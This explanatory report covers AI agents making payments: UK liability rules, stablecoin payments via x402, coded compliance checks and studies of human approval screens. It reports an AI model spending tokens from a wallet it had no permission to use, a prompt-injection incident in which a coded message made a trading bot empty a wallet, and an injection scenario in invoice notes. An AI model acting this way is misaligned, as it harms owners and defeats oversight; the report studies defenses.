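Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central bankers' conference on 30 June 2026 that relying on "a human in the loop for all agent actions" was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw a possible change of approach by the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

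Breeden gave no figures for how often people could realistically review agents' actions. Her statement concerned all actions, so it does not rule out human approval of some payments. She expected the biggest issues to be how users consent to multiple transactions, how disputes are settled, and who is liable for erroneous or fraudulent payments. She said more sophisticated governance and accountability rules "may be needed".

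#### The Treasury's questions

Two weeks later, the Treasury published its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which closed on 6 October. The Treasury acknowledged that the 2017 regulations predate modern AI and may not fully accommodate agents. In Question 15, it asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating.

That question may be worded too narrowly to cover the Lisbon flight. If the £180 payment was authorised, changing the liability rules for unauthorised payments wouldn't help the user. The Treasury would have to redefine consent to include the date, or create a right to a refund for some authorised payments.

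The UK government has also committed to revoking its regulations on strong customer authentication so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can write more flexible ones. The existing rules have reduced fraud, but a government-commissioned review found that they also make payments more cumbersome. The UK could therefore allow agents more freedom than the EU, whose new regulation keeps detailed authentication requirements.

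Another proposal in the consultation could help agents pay by bank transfer. If a customer asked, a bank might have to let a payment initiation service, a regulated firm that starts payments from customers' accounts, set up a mandate for a series of payments. If an agent's provider got the necessary licence, or worked with a firm that had one, the user could set the limits once and the bank would have a recognised form of consent to check.

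#### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles for a human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver signs off each action, while an observer sets standing rules and monitors the results.

Mills argues that uncertainty about liability keeps people in the approver role. A firm that can't tell who will bear a loss caused by somebody else's agent will probably make the customer confirm each step with it, whatever the customer authorised earlier. Human approval would then protect the firm from claims, even if customers stopped reading what they approved.

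The review recommends that the FCA lead the development of a framework for identifying agents, recording their mandates and allocating liability. Mills prefers to develop it within Open Finance, a programme for sharing customers' financial data between firms, so that it covers savings, insurance and loans as well as payments. However, the review says that agents may be adopted before this work is finished. The UK has no register of companies that operate agents, so a bank that receives an agent's request may be unable to tell it from an impostor's.

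#### Firms and senior managers stay responsible

In October, the FCA was planning a framework for agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out what it already expects of banks, technology companies and social media platforms. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the AI. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and how to control those risks in real time.

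A bank should also work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, given the possible liabilities, but it didn't decide who must refund a wrong payment such as the Saturday ticket.

Two existing sets of rules support these expectations. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Regulators know that agents sometimes misread instructions, so a bank that offered its own booking agent would struggle to argue that a booking for the wrong date was unforeseeable. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for their areas, and the FCA can take action against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

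Neither the Consumer Duty nor the Senior Managers Regime gives customers a right to a refund. Customers can't sue a firm simply for breaching the Consumer Duty, but they can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. The Senior Managers Regime doesn't cover firms that have only a payment or electronic money licence, and these firms may run the wallets that agents use. In Question 19, the Treasury asked whether making these firms' senior managers more accountable would help to manage financial crime. Such a change might close part of the gap.

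The FCA warned that calling a business a technology provider doesn't remove the need for authorisation (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a system that only passes card details to merchants may not need a licence, but a system that initiates payments or holds funds may. Two agents that look the same to a user could therefore come with different protections.

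### What each side wants

Banks have asked regulators not to move too early. Their trade body, UK Finance (2025), argued in November 2025 for industry input and for supervision aimed at specific points of uncertainty. Banks also have reason to fear that they will have to pay by default when an agent makes a wrong payment. Participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable warned that if regulators have authority over only financial firms, those firms will carry the compliance burden while the companies that build agents and protocols remain unregulated.

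Refusing all agents may not be safe for a bank. Freshfields asks whether the Consumer Duty effectively requires firms to accommodate autonomous payments when customers want them.

Agent providers tend to present themselves as go-betweens. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a pilot it has since withdrawn, and described ChatGPT as passing information between the buyer and the merchant, who handled the order and the payment. That description fits a purchase the user confirms, but is less convincing when the provider's model has chosen the date.

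The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes merchants as "waiting to be told what to move towards" and examines who they think should bear the loss in a dispute over a £2,000 agent purchase. An airline that accepted a valid order has a strong argument for keeping the money, and it may have turned away another passenger for that seat.

Merchants can decide which agents may use their sites, and several roundtable participants expected this to matter more than consumers' choices. A merchant might admit only agents whose providers promise to cover mistakes, or only agents that favour its own products.

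Consumer organisations have generally wanted firms to bear more of the loss. Which?, the largest in the UK, opposed the regulator's 2024 decision to cut the maximum refund for scams from £415,000 to £85,000. In the US, Consumer Reports has worked with Stanford researchers on "loyal agents" that must put the user's interests first. A participant in the roundtable proposed a similar legal duty. It would be most useful when a merchant supplies the agent and could profit from steering customers to more expensive products.

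Consumers may not realise how little protection they have. Mills reports that about 26 per cent of UK adults trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, although few know that the usual routes to compensation won't apply. GoCardless' blog post *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* reports that 64 per cent of UK consumers surveyed were open to AI managing their recurring payments. GoCardless sells recurring payment services but argues that the customer should keep the final say at every stage.

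### Splitting the cost of scams, and of agents' mistakes

The UK already requires refunds for some payments that the customer authorised. In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster persuades the victim to send a bank transfer. Since 7 October 2024, the victim's payment firm has had to refund up to £85,000 and can recover half of the refund from the firm that received the money. If a consumer loses £100,000, the two firms pay £42,500 each and the consumer loses the remaining £15,000.

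The rule covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities that send money between UK accounts. Firms normally have five business days to pay and may deduct an excess of up to £100, though not from vulnerable customers. According to Browne Jacobson's *Romance fraud, online scams and cyber fraud* (2024), a complex case can take up to 35 days, and customers who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence get nothing.

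The equal split gives both firms a reason to prevent scams. The sending firm can warn the customer or delay the transfer, and UK law now allows a delay of up to 72 hours for suspected scams. The receiving firm can detect and close accounts that fraudsters use. Before the rule, it had much less reason to do so, because the losses fell mainly on the victim or the sending firm.

The Saturday ticket falls outside this rule because nobody deceived the user and most people pay for flights by card. A transfer to a fake travel agency is a harder case, because the rule applies when a fraudster deceives a consumer into paying, and here the fraudster deceived the consumer's agent. If regulators consider the agent a tool, they could reasonably say that the fraudster deceived the consumer through it. They would do well to settle this before many agents can make bank transfers.

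#### Who would share the loss

Splitting the cost of an agent's mistakes equally between the sending and receiving firms would make little sense. If an agent books a flight for the wrong day, the airline's bank can't know that the user wanted to fly on Friday, but the agent's provider can because it has the user's request. It would make more sense to split the cost between the provider and the user's bank, but the FCA may have no authority over the provider.

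Splitting losses equally could also weaken the incentive of the firm best placed to prevent the error. Suppose an agent's provider sells £180 tickets, and 5 in every 1,000 have the wrong date, which makes them worthless. A confirmation screen showing the date would let users catch 4 of those 5 errors, but it would cost the provider an average of 40p per booking because some customers would give up. The screen would prevent losses averaging 72p per booking, so a provider liable for the full loss would gain by adding it. A provider liable for half would save only 36p, less than the screen costs.

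- Without the screen, wrong dates cost 0.005 × £180 = 90p per booking.
- With it, they cost 0.001 × £180 = 18p, a saving of 72p.
- A provider that bears the whole loss gains 72p for 40p and adds the screen.
- A provider that bears half the loss gains only 36p for 40p and leaves it out.

The bank would save the other 36p, so it could pay the provider to add the screen. A large bank and a large provider could make such an agreement, but it would be hard to arrange among thousands of firms. A regulator could instead make the provider bear the whole loss, or reduce the provider's share if it had shown the date.

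A £100 excess would give the customer a reason to check the agent's payments. It would also cut the refund on a £180 ticket by more than half and eliminate the refund on a £60 pair of shoes. Since agents mostly make small purchases, an excess copied from the scam rule would leave many users with no refund.

### Whether a firm's liability can replace supervision

The case for relying on liability is that providers, unlike customers, see errors across millions of purchases and can correct the software once for everybody. They can also compare the date in the request with the date on the ticket every time, without approval fatigue.

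Historical evidence from cash machine disputes suggests that firms take more care when they can't pass losses to customers. In the US, banks had to prove that a customer was mistaken, while in Britain customers carried most of the burden. The security researcher Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that British banks had grown careless as a result and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security. The comparison involves only a few countries, which also differed in other ways.

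Liability can also help decide when to involve a person. In the example above, the provider would add a screen for a £180 ticket if it bore the whole loss. It would skip the screen for a £10 grocery order with the same error rate, because the screen would save only 4p. Customers would then see fewer requests and might read the remaining ones more carefully.

However, refunds could have the opposite effect on customers, who may stop checking the screen if they know that the provider will pay for mistakes. If they caught only 1 error in 5 instead of 4 in 5, the screen would save 18p per booking and no longer justify its cost. The provider would then have to rely on automatic checks, which work for a date but less well for an instruction such as "a hotel my mother would like".

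Providers would also face false claims. A user whose meeting is moved or cancelled might say that the agent booked the wrong day. To defend itself, the provider would have to keep the original request, which adds to the conflict between record-keeping and data protection. Refunds would be easiest to administer where the user had approved a structured instruction, so even a liability-based system would benefit from some human involvement at the start.

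If refunds become expensive, firms may also add more supervision instead of improving their agents. Mills predicts repeated confirmations where liability is unclear, but a bank that is clearly liable for every mistake might demand them too. The rule would have to discourage meaningless approvals, for example by not reducing the firm's liability when the customer approved a screen that omitted the date.

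Compensation also can't undo every loss. A £180 refund doesn't get the user to a wedding on Friday, and an agent's missed rent payment could cost a tenant far more than the bank returns. Users have good reason to check the details of such payments themselves, whoever is liable.

A refund right is only useful if the firm can pay. If a small provider released a faulty update that put the wrong date on 50,000 tickets at £180 each, it would owe £9 million. Roundtable participants suggested requiring insurance or a deposit for higher-value transactions, similar to the arrangements that protect clearing systems. An insurer would probably want evidence of the agent's error rate before setting a premium, and might insist on human approval for payments above a certain amount.

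## Stablecoin payments with compliance checks in code

To get a refund for an agent's mistake, a customer needs a bank, card network or agent provider that can return the money. With stablecoins there may be no such firm, so checks have to work before the payment settles. Some developers are therefore writing legal checks into the payment system.

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep its value steady, usually by holding reserves in an ordinary currency. USDC, for example, tracks the US dollar. The tokens exist on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. Each holder has an address, which works like an account number, and a private key for signing payments from it. A wallet is software that manages the key. The blockchain accepts any payment with a valid signature, whether a person or a program made it, so an agent with a key can spend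 money without a card or a bank account.

### A five-cent payment with x402

x402 lets a web server charge for a page or a service in the same exchange in which software requests it. The name comes from 402, "Payment Required", a response code that web standards reserved in the 1990s and developers hardly used. Coinbase, a US crypto exchange, developed the method. The Linux Foundation now hosts its governing body, whose 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

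Suppose a furniture importer's agent needs a forecast of delays at a port, which costs 5 cents. Based on Coinbase's *How it works*, the payment goes as follows:

1. The agent requests the forecast from the provider's server.
2. The server replies with the price, the address to pay, and the tokens and networks it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for 0.05 USDC, which specifies the amount, recipient, network and expiry time. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
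4. The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks and submits payments for sellers. The facilitator verifies it.
5. The server prepares the forecast.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
7. The server sends the forecast and confirms the payment.

The buyer pays after the seller does the work but before seeing the result. No person has to approve anything, which Base's *Pay for services with x402* presents as an advantage.

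Coinbase charges sellers a tenth of a cent per payment after the first 1,000 each month. It aims to settle 95 per cent of payments within 0.9 seconds on Base and 1.5 seconds on Solana. A card processor's fixed fee, often about 30 cents in the United States, would be six times the price of the forecast.

Facilitators are a weak point. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) examined 15 major facilitators and found 31 vulnerabilities, many of them mismatches between what a facilitator checks and what it executes. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) describes how a facilitator may stop waiting and report failure while the blockchain is still processing the payment. If the agent then signs a new authorisation, the importer can pay twice. The same study found that one operator handled settlement for 195 of the 263 active merchants on Base, so a fault at that operator would affect most of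 those merchants.

### Attaching the rules to the payment

Coinbase's service screens the payer and the recipient against US sanctions lists before each payment settles, but anyone can run a facilitator without this screening. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) proposes making the checks a condition of the transfer. See works at the Monetary Authority of Singapore and Tan at Singapore's media and technology regulator, though they write in their own names.

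Their design relies on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. It has four main parts:

- **Compliance agent:** an AI agent that takes the buyer's signed authorisation and submits it for checking.
- **Policy wrapper:** a smart contract through which the payment has to pass.
- **Policy manager:** a second smart contract, which decides which checks to run and collects the results.
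- **Checks:** separate modules, such as one for sanctions and one for the source of the buyer's funds.

The wrapper and the manager come from Global Layer One, a project that involves several large banks and the central banks of England, France and Singapore. Ledger Insights' *Global Layer One launches tokenized asset toolkits* explains that the wrapper is separate from the token, so the same stablecoin can have different wrappers in different countries. The software that applies the rules will often run outside the blockchain, because banks' existing systems are cheaper to operate there. A smart contract then has to rely on the result those systems return.

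Each payment gets one of three results. PASS means it settles immediately. FAIL means it breaks a rule and must not settle. PENDING means evidence is missing, so no money moves until the parties agree on what to do. The blockchain keeps a record of the result, linked to the transaction.

Suppose the importer's agent wants to pay a supplier 1,500 USDC, and the policy requires proof of the source of funds for payments above 1,000 USDC. The compliance check returns PENDING. The compliance agent proposes paying 1,000 now and locking the other 500 in escrow, a smart contract that holds money until a condition is met. The importer submits an attestation, perhaps a signed statement from its bank, and the compliance agent releases the rest.

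This lets honest trade continue, but it also releases two thirds of the money before the evidence arrives, which might be enough for a money launderer. Some EU thresholds apply to the combined value of linked transactions, and US law makes it a crime to split transactions to evade some reporting requirements. A bank that adopted the design would need to decide whether the first part of the payment may go ahead at all.

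Like AP2's limits, these checks still work if planted text has manipulated the agent, so a payment to a sanctioned company returns FAIL. But the wrapper checks only payments sent through it. If the agent's key can also send the underlying tokens directly, a manipulated agent can bypass every check, so the wallet must block direct transfers.

#### A demonstration with two payments

See and Tan tested the design in two demonstration scenarios. In the first, all the checks returned PASS and the payment settled. In the second, the payment exceeded the source-of-funds threshold, and the agents went through the split and the escrow. See and Tan did not demonstrate a FAIL. In Chainlink's *Policy Management*, a commercial product with a similar structure, the checks run in order and a single rejection cancels the whole transaction, which gives an idea of what should happen after a FAIL.

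See and Tan report no costs or delays. Coinbase's targets are for a simpler payment, and extra smart contracts would add fees and computing time. A PENDING payment is delayed until the buyer finds the evidence, which could take days. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but not that they are fast, cheap or hard to attack.

#### Decisions that go to a person

No step in the demonstration involves a human reviewer. See and Tan want safeguards that work when people "are not continuously in the loop", and they regard the pending payment's completion without manual intervention as a success. People still decide the thresholds, the sources of sanctions data and whose attestations count, and whoever can change these standing rules can also switch them off.

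Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, leaves more decisions to people. A small payment to an approved data provider can go through automatically. A new recipient, an unusual amount or a change to the wallet's permissions should go to a person, and a severe anomaly should suspend the agent's authority. Gong also wants people to review some decisions when the agent seems too certain, because an attacker can make a model sound confident.

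### What code can check and what needs judgement

| Question | What code can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount allowed? | A limit per payment and a running total | Whether the limit suits the task |
| May this recipient be paid? | A list of approved addresses | Whether a new supplier is genuine |
| Is anyone under sanctions? | Names and addresses on official lists | Hidden owners and disguised identities |
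| Is the purpose suspicious? | Unusual sizes, timing or patterns | Whether there is an innocent explanation |
| Is the customer treated fairly? | Whether everyone faces the same rule | Whether the rule shuts out honest people |
| Did the user want this? | Whether the payment fits the instruction as written | What the user meant |

Limits are the easiest to enforce, but one that covers many payments, such as the monthly grocery budget, requires a running total. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang et al., 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, identifies the lack of a running total as a general weakness of systems that judge each transaction separately. Coinbase's software for buyers can limit single payments and totals, and restrict payments to approved recipients. When it can't tell whether a payment went through, it counts the money as spent, so a fault leaves the agent with too little to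 spend rather than too much. These controls exist only for programs written in TypeScript, and a developer has to turn them on.

A program that only searches sanctions lists can miss blocked parties. The US Treasury also blocks companies in which sanctioned people together own at least half, even if the companies aren't on any list, and a program can apply this rule only if somebody has found out who owns them. A sanctioned person can also create a new blockchain address in seconds, and that address won't be on a list yet.

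Suspicious activity is even harder to check in code. The importer's supplier may suddenly ask for payment to a new address because it has changed banks, because a criminal has taken over its email, or because it is laundering money. An employee can phone the supplier and ask. A firm that decides to report a suspicion to the authorities generally may not tell the customer, so a design that records results where the customer can read them is unsuitable for this check. Public records also conflict with data protection, because blockchain entries about a person's finances are hard to delete.

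A source-of-funds rule can be unfair even if it applies to everyone in the same way. Someone who saved cash wages for years may be unable to produce the required attestation, and a compliance agent that accepts only one kind of proof will keep them waiting indefinitely.

These checks don't test whether the user wanted the purchase, and neither do AP2's signed limits for card purchases. If the agent orders 40 oak tables instead of 40 oak chairs from an approved supplier, every module returns PASS.

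### What the buyer can undo

Settled x402 payments have no chargebacks. Coinbase says this protects sellers from fraudulent reversals and leaves it to buyers to choose carefully whom they pay. To give a refund, a seller sends the buyer a new payment. CryptoSlate compares x402 to cash for this reason.

The buyer of the Saturday ticket would give up little by paying in USDC, because a card dispute would usually fail anyway. A buyer who paid a fake travel agency would give up much more, because they would have to find the fraudster instead of disputing the charge.

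A transfer can be final on the blockchain while the payer still has a legal claim. An importer can sue a supplier that doesn't deliver, and a firm that lost control of a customer's key may have to compensate the customer. A stablecoin's issuer can often freeze tokens at a particular address, usually because of a court order or a sanctions rule. Freezing stolen tokens stops the thief from spending them but doesn't return them to their owner, and it comes too late if the thief has already exchanged them.

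Escrow could restore some protection. *TessPay* (2026) proposes a contract that locks the buyer's money and releases it only when the seller submits proof that it did the task. Otherwise, the buyer gets the money back. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes refundable purchases with later delivery. These contracts suit results that software can verify, such as the arrival of a file, but they can't determine whether the port forecast was good. A seller also may not want to wait for payment on a 5-cent sale.

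### Two losses from agents' wallets

Two incidents in 2026 show how an agent can lose money with valid transactions. Both involved tokens with volatile prices, not stablecoins, but the transfers were just as hard to reverse.

In February, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away almost everything it held. Its developer, pashpashpash, explains in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that the agent had a wallet with $50,000 and often sent small gifts to strangers who asked for money on social media. Strangers had also created a token in its name and given it 5 per cent of the supply. After a software crash, the developer restarted the agent and told it to catch up by reading its old conversations. From these it learned to send gifts again, but not that it already owned 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 worth for its next gift, mistook its full balance for the amount it had just bought,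 and sent it all.

The gift was worth about $450,000 on paper. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* reports that the recipient made only about $40,000, because large sales push down the price of a thinly traded token. Nobody had attacked the agent. The developer had checked on it that day and thought it was back to normal, so live monitoring didn't help. A limit of $500 per transfer would have stopped the payment, as long as the software had access to the token's price.

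The second loss, in May, was a case of prompt injection. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes how a user of the social network X reportedly asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to translate a coded message. The translation was a payment order, and a trading bot called Bankrbot carried it out. The transfer emptied a wallet linked to Grok of tokens worth about $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives a lower value and reports Bankr's statement that about 80 per cent of the funds were returned. The blockchain had no means of forcing their return. A list of approved recipients would have blocked the transfer, and so would a requirement that a person approve large transfers.

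Limits on an agent's own wallet don't stop it from spending from other wallets it can access. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June, an OpenAI research model testing a trading app failed to get free test tokens and spent some from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real value, but an owner protecting real money would have needed to keep the wallet's key where no agent could find it.

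### EU and US rules

In the EU, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has covered stablecoins since June 2024 and other crypto-asset services since December 2024. It classes USDC and other tokens that track one official currency as e-money tokens. The issuer has to be a bank or an e-money institution, and holders can exchange their tokens for money at face value at any time. This right does not help a holder whose agent has already sent the tokens to the wrong address.

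Payment law can also apply. In June 2025, the European Banking Authority advised national supervisors to treat transfers of e-money tokens on behalf of customers as payment services, and to require a payment licence for them from March 2026. A firm that holds a user's key may therefore have to apply strong customer authentication, which is a problem when the user is absent, as it is with cards. If the user keeps the key on their own computer, no payment firm is involved on their side and nobody has to authenticate them, even though these payers have the fewest ways to get money back.

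EU crypto firms must also identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Under the "travel rule", they must send the names of the payer and recipient with each transfer. The EU version applies to transfers of any amount, except those made with some devices that people use only to buy goods and services. For transfers above €1,000 to or from a customer's own wallet, the firm must check that the customer controls the wallet.

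In the United States, the GENIUS Act of 2025 regulates stablecoin issuers. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027 and requires issuers to hold full reserves, run anti-money-laundering programmes and be able to freeze tokens on a lawful order. Companies that move crypto-assets for others are usually "money transmitters", which must register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, and apply a travel rule to transfers of $3,000 or more. Sanctions law binds everyone in the country, so an importer whose agent pays a sanctioned supplier can be liable without knowing about it. Refund rights are less certain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in January 2025 to interpret Regulation E as covering stablecoin accounts, then withdrew the proposal that May.

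#### Who the regulated firm is

An agent can't hold a licence or owe a refund. Gong argues that the legally responsible party remains a person or an institution, even when software chooses the supplier and signs the payment. Neither MiCA nor US law has a special category for agents, so legal responsibility depends mainly on who controls the key. The criteria in FinCEN's 2019 guidance are who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the intermediary has total independent control over the money.

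| Who controls the key | Probable position in the EU | Probable position in the US |
|---|---|---|
| A user or company buying for itself | No regulated firm on the payer's side | Not a money transmitter |
| An agent provider, for its customers | The provider needs a crypto licence, and perhaps a payment licence | The provider is a money transmitter |
| User and provider, who must both sign | Unclear, depends on the provider's actual control | Provider probably not a money transmitter if it only adds a second signature |
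| The user, while a facilitator submits the payment | The facilitator may be providing a transfer service | Less likely to be a money transmitter, since it can't redirect the money |

Often the agent doesn't hold the key. In Coinbase's managed wallets, the key stays inside protected hardware, and the agent's software asks for a signature. A developer who can request signatures to move customers' money may still legally control it, and would be wise to get legal advice before launching the service.

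The Grok-linked wallet would be hard to place in any of these rows. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered it and that it could be controlled only through Grok's X account. A supervisor would probably start with Bankr, whose system had created the wallet automatically.

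## Experiments on whether people refuse bad requests

Decisions that software can't make usually go to a person at an approval screen. Several experiments have measured how often people refuse requests they should refuse. Most used volunteers and invented tasks, and few involved payments.

### Four screens for the same request

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Planted text in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks harmless. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

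Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed an approval screen for such cases and compared it with three others:

- **Ordinary prompt:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact action:** the description plus the details of what the agent will do, such as the file and the recipient.
- **Log:** all of this, plus the user's original instruction and a list of the agent's earlier steps in order of time.
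- **Consequence screen:** the same facts as the log, arranged around the effect of the action. Here it would state that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send them to the auditor. It points to the log entries behind this statement but leaves the user to judge whether the action breaks the instruction.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and procurement.

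| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

With the ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The consequence screen more than halved that rate, but people took twice as long to decide and also refused more of the legitimate requests. They rated the workload at 44.3 out of 100 for the log and 43.0 for the consequence screen, compared with 27.3 for the ordinary prompt.

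Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log alone accounted for 22.5 points of the 30.8-percentage-point difference between the ordinary prompt and the consequence screen.

It is less certain that arranging the facts differently helps. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests when shown the log and 29 of 120 when shown the consequence screen. After adjusting for task type and differences between people, the researchers estimate that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent credible interval, which very probably contains the true effect, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8 points, so the screen may have had no effect.

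The main problem is that only 20 people used each screen. Each screen had different volunteers, so a few unusually careful people in one group could explain a gap of ten approvals. Even if every decision were independent, the interval would run from about 20 points fewer to 3 points more. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this large, a study would need about 455 unsafe requests per screen, or at least 76 people per screen. The researchers also didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

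The consequence screen didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain a long chain. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen.

#### When software has to work out the consequence

The volunteers always saw correct statements. In real use, software would have to work out the consequence first, and a wrong statement could mislead people who trust it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from, and it detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test.

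The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. An agent running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, carried out unsafe actions in 52 of 120 attacked runs. When the monitor blocked everything it classified as unsafe or couldn't assess, that number fell to 6, and the agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104.

This works only if the monitor has a complete record of every step. When part of the record was missing, the monitor detected 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Blocking the unclear cases reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7 per cent. The researchers suggest sending those cases to a person instead.

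### The same rates applied to 10,000 requests

Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which is far more than a working payment system would see. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests are bad and that people approve and refuse at the same rates as in the study:

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 5.5 | 833 | 45 |
| Exact action | 4.3 | 999 | 65 |
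| Log | 3.3 | 1,249 | 107 |
| Consequence screen | 2.4 | 1,415 | 92 |

For the ordinary prompt, 55.0 per cent of the 10 bad requests is 5.5, and 8.3 per cent of the 9,990 good requests is 833. At the median of 16.3 seconds each, 10,000 decisions take about 45 hours. This treats the median as an average, so the real totals are probably higher, because a few slow decisions raise an average more than a median.

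The consequence screen stops about three more bad requests than the ordinary prompt, but people also refuse 583 more good ones and spend 47 more hours on review. Stopping each additional bad request therefore takes about 15 more hours and leads to 189 more wrong refusals. If an hour of review costs $25 and each wrong refusal causes $2 of trouble, each additional bad request stopped costs about $760. The consequence screen would be worthwhile for a company that pays $20,000 invoices but not for a shopper buying running shoes.

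Nearly all the refusals in this example are mistakes. With the consequence screen, people refuse about 1,423 requests, and fewer than 8 of those are bad. Reviewers who noticed this would have good reason to refuse less often, and they would then let more bad requests through.

### What changes when bad requests are rare

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When targets become rare, the share that people miss can rise from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. People can still tell targets from other objects about as well as before, but they want stronger evidence before they report a target.

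*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated baggage in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. If the miss rate also quadrupled with the consequence screen, people would approve 97 per cent of unsafe requests. The increase may well be different, since approving a request involves reading rather than scanning an image, but the table above probably understates bad approvals and overstates wrong refusals. Real fraud can also be rarer than in the example. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) puts it at about 1 in 10,000 payments.

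The size of the shift also depends on feedback. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned how accurate their decisions were. Shoppers get partial feedback. They learn that an approval was right when the parcel arrives as expected, but they may never discover that the agent passed over a cheaper pair of shoes. Partial feedback could teach people to approve too readily, but none of the experiments on agents has tested this.

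#### Adding more reviewers

If a firm has several people review each request, they may together miss more bad requests than a single reviewer would. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

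The reason is that if each person is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority is even more likely to be wrong. If one person refuses a bad request with probability p, at least two of three people refuse it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With the ordinary prompt, one person approves 55 per cent of unsafe requests, and a majority vote of three people would approve 57.5 per cent. With the consequence screen, one person approves 24.2 per cent, and a majority vote of three would approve 14.7 per cent. Improving the screen should therefore take priority over adding reviewers.

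A firm could instead require all three people to approve. With the ordinary prompt, only 17 per cent of unsafe requests would get through, but only 77 per cent of legitimate ones would. These figures hold only if people make mistakes independently, and in practice a request that deceives one reviewer is likely to deceive the next.

#### Adding known bad cases

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20 per cent of the images that needed labels. People missed fewer of them when cancerous cells made up 50 per cent, rather than 20 per cent, of the other images, on which they received feedback. A bank could therefore insert known errors into its reviewers' work to train them as well as test them, if it told them afterwards what they had missed. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting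 test cases didn't improve detection over having two people screen each image.

### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

An overseer may also have to follow an agent through a whole shopping trip. Tang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), using 16 imitation websites. Each site had a different dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into choices they might not otherwise make. For example, one site added an extra item to the cart, and another ticked a box in advance to allow data sharing.

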